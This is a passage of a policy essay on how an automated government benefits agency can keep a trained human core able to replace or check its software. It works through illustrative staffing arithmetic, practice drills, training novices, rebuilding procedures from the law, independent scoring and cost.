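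EU data protection law gives agencies a more direct reason to keep these skills, since people can generally have a human review a significant decision that software alone has made about them. An agency must therefore keep some staff who can decide cases. These reviewers mostly see decisions that went against the claimant, though, because nobody appeals against a benefit granted by mistake, so they get little practice at recognising that kind of error.

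American federal rules are similar. Since April 2025, agencies must have trained staff and human oversight for high-impact AI (roughly, systems whose output is a main basis for decisions about people's rights or safety). They must stop using a system that doesn't meet the minimum standards, but they don't have to keep a workforce that could replace it. Under the federal guide to contingency planning for computer systems, manual processing is an option but is typically acceptable only for short disruptions.

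The rules that keep manual skills in practice have other purposes. Airlines' landing requirements exist for safety and California's 1 percent count exists to catch errors, but both preserve skills because someone has to do the work each time. In 2009, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the use of voting computers in the 2005 federal election was unconstitutional because citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without special technical knowledge. Germans vote on paper and count the ballots by hand partly for that reason. The court based its ruling on the public nature of elections, and no court has applied the same requirement to tax bills or disability claims.

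## Designing exercises for an automated government function

No general law sets how much manual ability an agency must keep, so its managers would have to choose, and recent proposals give them little help. The British civil service union FDA and the Fabian Society, a think tank, want departments to set aside at least 2.5 percent of working time for training, according to FDA's *Back civil servants to ‘rewire Whitehall’, report urges*. That is five or six days a year, and the training seems to be for working with AI, not without it. The National Audit Office's *Effective government workforce planning is key* advises British departments to fill staffing gaps early and test their plans against several possible futures, but the skills it singles out are digital, data, AI, cyber and project delivery. *The government’s AI efficiency numbers look good. That should worry you*, a FedScoop opinion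 piece on American agencies, is more relevant. It argues that agencies should find out whether staff get better or worse at contributing something of their own once AI does part of the work.

The closest thing to a programme is *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) by Gan and Gan, an economist and an AI safety researcher. They suggest a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and a supervised return to work for people who have fallen below the minimum. They leave each organisation to measure how much unaided checking it needs.

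### Sizing the trained core

A hypothetical benefits agency decides 2,000,000 cases a year. It once used 4,000 caseworkers to do this, each deciding 500 cases a year, but software now decides nearly all cases. These figures, and those derived from them, are illustrative.

An official who decides 500 cases a year spends about three hours on each, which is plausible for a disability claim. Simpler claims go much faster. In California an experienced official could decide 24 unemployment claims a day, and at that rate about 380 people could decide all two million cases in a year. So an agency first has to know how long its cases take by hand, and it may not know this if nobody has timed one for ten years.

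The agency can't keep 4,000 people in practice for an emergency, but it can keep a trained core who would teach the rest. Suppose each trained person can bring k newcomers up to standard in a training period of length p, and the newcomers can then teach in their turn. The number of trained people grows by a factor of 1 + k every period. To have N people within time D, the agency must start with

N / (1 + k)^(D/p)

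people. With k = 3, p = 6 months and D = 12 months, there are two rounds of training, and the core is 4,000/16 = 250. They become 1,000 after six months and 4,000 after a year. If each person can train only one newcomer at a time, the core has to be 1,000.

| Time allowed to restore 4,000 staff | Core if each person trains three | Core if each person trains one |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1,000 | 2,000 |
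| 12 months | 250 | 1,000 |
| 18 months | 63 | 500 |
| 24 months | 16 | 250 |

With k = 3, an agency that can wait another six months needs a core a quarter of the size. But five resignations would remove almost a third of a core of 16, and most of the final workforce would have learned from people who were beginners a few months before. Inexperienced teachers are a weakness even in the twelve-month plan, where 750 of the 1,000 teachers in the second round would have only just qualified. If the agency trusts only the original core to teach, it needs a core of about 570 with k = 3 and about 1,330 with k = 1.

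California had an unplanned test of something like this in 2020, when the pandemic flooded its Employment Development Department with unemployment claims. Richardson and Pahlka (2020) found in *Employment Development Department Strike Team Detailed Assessment and Recommendations* that learning to process claims took six months, even after the department had worked to shorten the training, and that the manual was 800 pages long. In four units, staff numbers rose from 659 in January to 2,028 in August, partly because managers moved people from other work. This threefold rise in seven months was slower than the fourfold rise in six months that k = 3 requires.

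Output on key tasks fell anyway. The department had taken experienced staff off claims to teach new hires, who couldn't yet decide claims themselves. The Legislative Analyst's Office, in *Overseeing Improvements at EDD During COVID 19* (2020), agreed that training new hires had slowed experienced staff, as had remote work and the surge in claims. Richardson and Pahlka advised against letting new hires work overtime in their first three months, because the extra hours only made more work for experienced colleagues. California was teaching online, in groups of up to 180, so a prepared agency might do better. But an agency that has never measured k would be rash to plan on a value of 3.

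The formula fails when training takes longer than the time allowed, because nobody qualifies before the first round ends. California's specialists in recomputing awards needed three years of experience, schooling and tests to move up from the entry grade to the next. An agency has to keep as many such specialists as it would need on the first day.

### The cases that pile up meanwhile

Restoring the staff within a year would not restore the service in that time. A million cases arrive in the first six months. The core of 250 could decide about 60,000 of them at the old pace, but only if they did no teaching. In the second six months, 1,000 people could decide at most 250,000, again only if they did no teaching. The agency would end the year with at least 1.7 million undecided cases. Its 4,000 staff would have just enough capacity for new cases, so the backlog would never shrink.

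The agency therefore needs a plan, written in advance, for the cases it will not examine. It could keep paying existing claimants what they received last month and decide only new claims. It would also need people besides the 250 teachers to handle urgent cases. If 5 percent of cases are urgent, 50,000 will arrive in the first six months, which is full-time work for 200 people.

People the agency starts training after the failure cannot help with those first cases. In Gan and Gan's calculation, an organisation loses a tenth of its ability every period, and new training first helps four periods after the failure. To have at least 1 unit of ability until then, it must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.372. At those rates the agency would want about 275 people for urgent cases on top of the minimum of 250 for teaching, for a core of about 525. For simplicity, the rest of the example uses 250.

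### How much practice the core needs

If each of the 250 people in the core decides 400 real cases a year, the agency must reserve 100,000 cases for them, or 5 percent of its caseload. Deciding 400 cases is four-fifths of the old workload per person and leaves about a day a week for teaching, tests and drills. A core of 1,000 would need 20 percent of the caseload.

The figure of 400 is a judgement, and a much lower one is defensible. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an American power reactor operator keeps an active licence by working at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter, which is about 11 percent of full-time work. The same share of a caseworker's year would be about 55 cases, and the agency would have to reserve only 0.7 percent. But the reactor rule is a safety standard rather than an experimental result, and the operators also practise rare faults on simulators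 and take an operating test every year. The Polish doctors found fewer growths without AI even though they were still doing nearly half their examinations unaided. The evidence doesn't show whether the right number is nearer 55 or 400.

The higher number is preferable partly because it exposes caseworkers to a wider variety of claims. If a type of claim makes up one case in a thousand, a caseworker who decides 400 random cases a year will see it about every two and a half years, compared with about every 18 years for one who decides 55. Even two and a half years is a long time between refreshers for a difficult type of claim, so the agency should also reserve a larger share of the rare types.

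Giving all the reserved cases to a full-time core also seems better than spreading them across the staff. If the agency still has 1,000 staff who work with the software, dividing 100,000 cases among them would give each person 100, done between assisted ones. The Polish doctors switched between the two kinds of work, while the Norwegian doctors, who stopped using AI altogether, showed no clear loss of skill. The two studies differ in too many other ways to be strong evidence, but a separate core is also easier to supervise.

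Members of a full-time core might be easier to recruit than ordinary staff but harder to keep, because the work keeps them employable elsewhere. In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) model firms that keep workers involved in production to preserve fallback skill, and point out that other employers value that skill too.

### Four layers of practice

Reserved cases keep individuals in practice, but they don't show whether an office can function without its computers, whether the core staff can teach, or whether everyone is applying the right rules. The agency needs a different exercise to test each of these.

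| Exercise | How often | Main support from earlier cases | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved cases, from intake to appeal | Every working day | Weapons designers and engineers who practised only parts of the job | 400 cases a person |
| Unannounced days of manual fallback | One office at a time, and all together every few years | Reserve-ship drills; the Irish and German cyberattacks | The length of the drill |
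| Novices trained from nothing | Every year | Ise; the lost recipe for Fogbank | The size of the group |
| Forms, records and procedures rebuilt from the law | Every five years, and after a change in the law | Ise; Australia's unlawful benefit cancellations | The five-year interval |

A reserved case should be an end-to-end exercise in which one person takes the application as it arrived, asks for missing evidence, interviews the claimant if necessary, decides, calculates the payment, writes the letter and defends the decision on appeal. The core should get routine cases as well as difficult ones, even though the difficult ones seem the best use of an expert's time. *Banking AI Gains Without Hollowing Workforce Capabilities*, an article by master's students at the London School of Economics, argues that the tasks AI automates most easily are often the ones through which professionals build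 their judgement. The article is a reflection, not a study, but it fits what Bainbridge wrote about plant operators.

Because appeals give only one-sided feedback, a second member of the core should decide some of the same cases without seeing the first decision. Eight such cases per member each year would give 2,000 pairs of decisions, and the disagreements would be useful to discuss.

#### Days without the system

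In an unannounced drill, an outside inspector orders one office to work without its software. Staff have to find claimants in an offline copy of the records, decide who can't wait, make emergency payments and record everything on paper. These tasks were the first to fail in Anhalt-Bitterfeld and in the Irish health service. The drill should end only when staff have entered the paper decisions in the restored system and corrected the mismatches, since Irish hospitals still had that work to do months after their cyberattack.

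Most of these drills will go better than a real failure, because the rest of the agency is still running. If the agency has 40 offices, the core can send about six people to each when all the offices stop together, but many more when only one stops. Every few years, the agency should therefore stop all of them at once for several days. This will delay some payments, so the organisers should decide beforehand which ones must not be late.

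#### Novices from nothing

If 8 percent of the core leave every year, the agency has to replace 20 people. It can recruit people from outside who have never used the software and have the core teach them without it. Eight teachers with 24 newcomers would match the assumption that k = 3. The agency can then measure how long each newcomer takes to reach the standard on cases they haven't seen.

If 18 of the 24 trainees become competent in six months, each teacher has produced on average 2.25 competent people instead of three, and the core needed for a twelve-month recovery rises from 250 to about 380. Because the group is small, the long-run pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 88 percent, which would require a core of between about 300 and 570. The agency would have to combine several years' results before changing its plans much.

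It should also let last year's novices teach some of this year's. The twelve-month plan works only if newly qualified people can teach others, and I know of no benefits agency that has tried this. If the second group does noticeably worse than the first, the agency should use the larger core of about 570, whose original members do all the teaching.

#### Starting again from the law

People can also become practised at applying the wrong rule. *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2025) describes how this happened in Australia, where job seekers can lose their benefits if they repeatedly miss appointments or other required tasks. Until April 2022, the law required officials to reduce or cancel the payment of a persistent offender who had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in the law, so officials had to consider whether the penalty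 was appropriate in the person's circumstances.

The software kept cancelling payments as soon as an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse. Officials didn't use the new discretion either, and quality checks at the two responsible agencies missed the error. The head of the employment department paused these cancellations in July 2024, after 964 people had lost payments without the consideration the law required.

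Reserved cases would not have caught this mistake if the core had been using the same handbook, because it would have repeated the mistake every day. The Ombudsman advises that tests of an automated system begin from the legislation, and the same idea works for people. Every five years, a team of perhaps 30 would receive the statutes, regulations and court rulings, but not the handbook, the current forms or the software's rules. They would write new forms, a new record layout and new instructions, use them to decide 500 old cases, and compare the results with the original decisions. Each difference would point to a mistake either by the team or in the way the agency works.

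The team should include people from outside the agency. The Australian departments had convinced themselves that the amendment merely supported what they were already doing, and insiders asked to start from the law might well have read it the same way. The Ombudsman recommends a yearly course on how to make a lawful decision for all the officials concerned. This would help but might not change a belief that everyone shares.

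The five-year interval is based on how long staff stay. If 8 percent leave each year, about two-thirds of the team from one rebuilding will still be there for the next, compared with 43 percent if the interval were ten years. But the unlawful cancellations began and ended within 27 months, so a fixed cycle could have missed them. The agency should therefore also rebuild the relevant part whenever the law changes.

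### When people no longer trust the system

The scenarios so far assume that the software is unavailable. It may also be running but suspect, because an attacker has altered it, auditors have found that it treats some group unfairly, or nobody can explain its recent decisions. The core then has to be able to check the system as well as replace it, and can't do that if its practice depends on the system. An agency should plan for this from the start, because it can't make past practice independent of the system later.

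The software must not choose which cases go to the core, because it could send easy or unrepresentative ones, whether through a fault or by design. A simple method is to let the software decide every case first, print the day's case numbers, and then have an auditor draw five two-digit numbers in public. The 5 percent of cases whose numbers end in those digits go to the core. Since the draw comes after the software has finished, the software can't treat these cases differently. An extra draw for rare types of claim should rely on what claimants ticked on the form, not on the software's classification.

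The software's answers should stay sealed until the caseworker has decided. A summary of the file or a partly completed form can also give the answer away. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (2026), a paper on assistants for public officials, warns that caseworkers may gradually hand over critical tasks, though it presents this as a risk to design against, not a finding. Instructions alone are unlikely to prevent it, as Shen and Tamkin found with their programmers, so the core needs computers that can't reach the software.

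Independent people have to score the results. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission doesn't let instructors who know the content of an operator's exam direct the candidates' training, and it forbids reusing test material, even on a later day. Someone objected that the first rule requires too many staff. That would be a burden for a core staff of 250, so the agency could borrow examiners from another department. Borrowed examiners would also make it harder for managers to raise the scores afterwards, as managers at GSA did.

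One way to score the core is to plant cases with known errors among the real ones. Examiners should count sound cases that people wrongly reject as well as the errors they catch, since anyone who rejects everything will catch every error. A standard measure combines the two:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound cases rejected)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Someone who catches half the errors and rejects 5 percent of the sound cases scores about 1.6. Catching 90 percent of the errors while rejecting the same share of sound cases would require a score of about 2.9.

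Gan and Gan calculate that testing a caseworker on 100 faulty and 100 sound cases gives d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. That is precise enough to distinguish a d′ of 1.6 from one of 2.9, but not to detect a small yearly decline. The test would also take each caseworker nearly five months, so the agency can't examine individuals this way. If each member of the core instead gets eight planted cases a year, the agency has 2,000 results and can measure the group's d′ with an error of about 0.08. Someone would have to play the claimants, because caseworkers would otherwise soon learn to recognize planted cases when nobody answered the phone.

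Finally, the agency needs records outside the automated system. An offline copy protects against an outage, but it will contain any errors already in the database. The agency should also store the original applications and evidence separately, and check the copy by calling a random sample of claimants. If 1 percent of the records were wrong, calling 300 people would find at least one error about 95 percent of the time.

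Even a well-practised core would see only a fraction of what a distrusted system does. Gan and Gan concede that someone introducing errors deliberately could choose kinds that nobody had specified, or make more attempts than people can inspect. The core would be best at finding common errors in a random sample, and a rare, well-aimed fraud could go unnoticed in the other 95 percent of cases.

### Cost, and the case for doing less

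Suppose, again as an illustration, that one employee costs $100,000 a year. A core of 250 people costs $25 million a year, against $400 million for the old workforce. The other layers add the equivalent of only about 20 full-time posts: half a year's pay for 24 novices, a rebuilding by 30 people for six months every five years, and one drill day for 1,000 other staff. An agency short of money should therefore shrink the core and accept a slower recovery before it drops the drills.

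If automation removed 3,000 of the 4,000 posts, the programme would cost about 9 percent of the saving. With k = 1 and a core of 1,000, it would cost more than a third. The argument over cost therefore depends largely on k, which the agency can measure fairly cheaply by training novices.

Some agencies can justify a much smaller programme, or none. Gan and Gan accept that the human reserve can be small or even zero where an organisation can safely delay decisions, suspend the service or call on a second independent check. A parking-permit office could extend every permit for six months. A benefits agency could repeat each existing claimant's last payment, but new applicants have no earlier payment to repeat and may have nothing to live on.

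### What happens to the people in reserved cases

Reserved cases will usually take longer than automated ones. The software may answer in seconds, while in California a claim that needed manual processing took at least 21 days to decide. With 100,000 reserved cases a year, the delay would hurt many people who are short of money. The agency could put urgent reserved cases at the front of the core's queue and pay applicants a provisional amount after a week. Excluding urgent cases from the draw would be kinder in the short run, but the core would then get no practice at the cases that matter most in a crisis.

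If the software is more accurate than a person, reserving a case for a caseworker also puts the claimant at greater risk of an error, for the benefit of someone else in the future. Letting the caseworker consult the software would take away some of the practice and might not prevent the extra errors. Singh, Ghosh and Dai cite a meta-analysis in which people working with AI often did worse than the better of the two alone, especially when the AI was stronger.

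The sealed answers offer better protection. After the caseworker decides, someone opens the software's answer, and a third person reviews the case if the two differ. The claimant receives the higher amount until the review is finished. If the answers differ in 5 percent of reserved cases, the agency would need 5,000 reviews a year, which is work for ten people. It would sometimes overpay, and should bear that loss itself. When the software is under suspicion, its answers can no longer serve as a check, but there is also no longer a reason to think they would have been better than the caseworker's.

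Random selection may also treat two people in the same position differently. The draw is fair in that everyone has the same chance of selection, but this may not satisfy a claimant who waited three weeks while a neighbour got an answer at once. Treatment was not perfectly equal when 4,000 officials decided the cases either, and comparing the answers would show how often the method changes the outcome. The agency should still tell people that it has reserved their case and why. It also needs a clear legal basis, because a court might not accept staff training as a reason for a slower decision.

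Letting people opt out would bias the sample, because those in a hurry would leave. A compulsory draw is easier to defend if the agency can keep delays short and payments provisional. Otherwise, it should reserve fewer cases.

### Rules too complicated to apply by hand

Software makes complicated rules easy to apply, so legislators and officials may keep adding them. Outside reviewers' detailed assessments of the rules in the Australian compliance system ran to more than 200 pages, according to the *Statement from the Secretary in response to the independent assurance review* from DEWR, the employment department. An objector could reasonably say that nobody will ever apply such rules by hand, so practising is pointless.

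Staff can use calculators and spreadsheets in a manual fallback, provided that they can check how these work. For rules that still take too long to apply, the agency could prepare simpler emergency versions, such as a table of flat-rate payments by household size, and get legal authority for them in advance. The rebuilding would show which rules need this. If a team can't turn a rule into a form that people can use, that is a problem even if the software never fails, because officials who can't apply the rule will also struggle to tell whether the software has applied it correctly. Richardson and Pahlka recommended simplifying policy in California for a related reason, so that the department could expand and contract as demand changed. They also wanted more automation, but simplification and automation would help only if the agency kept people who understood the simplified rules.

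### Protecting the programme when nothing goes wrong

An exercise programme is easy to cut. Its benefits appear only when the automated system fails, and each year without a failure makes it look less necessary. By the time a failure happens, the people who cut the programme will probably have moved on.

In a simulation by Gan and Gan, organisations that look ahead and bear the full cost of any error they miss still let human skill decline as their automated checker improves. With the best checker, an organisation catches 99.3 percent of errors while the checker works and only 21.5 percent when it first fails. With the weakest, the figures are 86.8 and 75.0 percent. The organisation with the best checker still has lower costs overall, because failures are rare. These results come from a model, not measurements, but they suggest that appeals to long-term thinking may not save the exercise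 programme, because a manager who thinks about the long term but counts only average costs might still cut it.

The alternative is a fixed minimum that the agency must meet regardless of how likely a failure is. In the same simulation, requiring organisations to be able to catch half of all errors without the checker raised costs by about 15 percent for the one with the best checker. It did not raise costs for the two with weaker checkers, which already met the requirement. Reactor operators have a similar minimum, and one who misses the quarterly shifts must work 40 hours under supervision before returning to duty.

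That rule is effective because a plant cannot run without licensed operators. An automated benefits agency would run well without its core, so nobody would notice if the core disappeared. The legislature could create a similar consequence by letting the agency automate more types of cases only while the core passes its tests, and by having an outside auditor publish the results. A department might respond by making the tests easy, which is another reason to borrow the examiners.

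Requiring the agency or its supplier to buy insurance would probably not do the same job. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026) models markets for expert services and finds that more liability cover helps buyers tell who has kept their skills only if insurers inspect the actual practice. The model fits a public agency only loosely, because the agency isn't selling to customers who can go elsewhere, but an insurer who never inspects the core would know no more about its condition than the legislature does.

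An agency also can't count on getting the skills back by switching the software off later. *AI Debris* (2026) uses the term "capability debris" for the lost judgement, missing staff and lowered confidence that remain after an organisation removes a failed system. Cutting the core may therefore take years to reverse, so a legislature should first ask for the latest measurements of k and p. It should ask for test results rather than certificates of completed hours, since US Army officers signed many such certificates for training that never took place.
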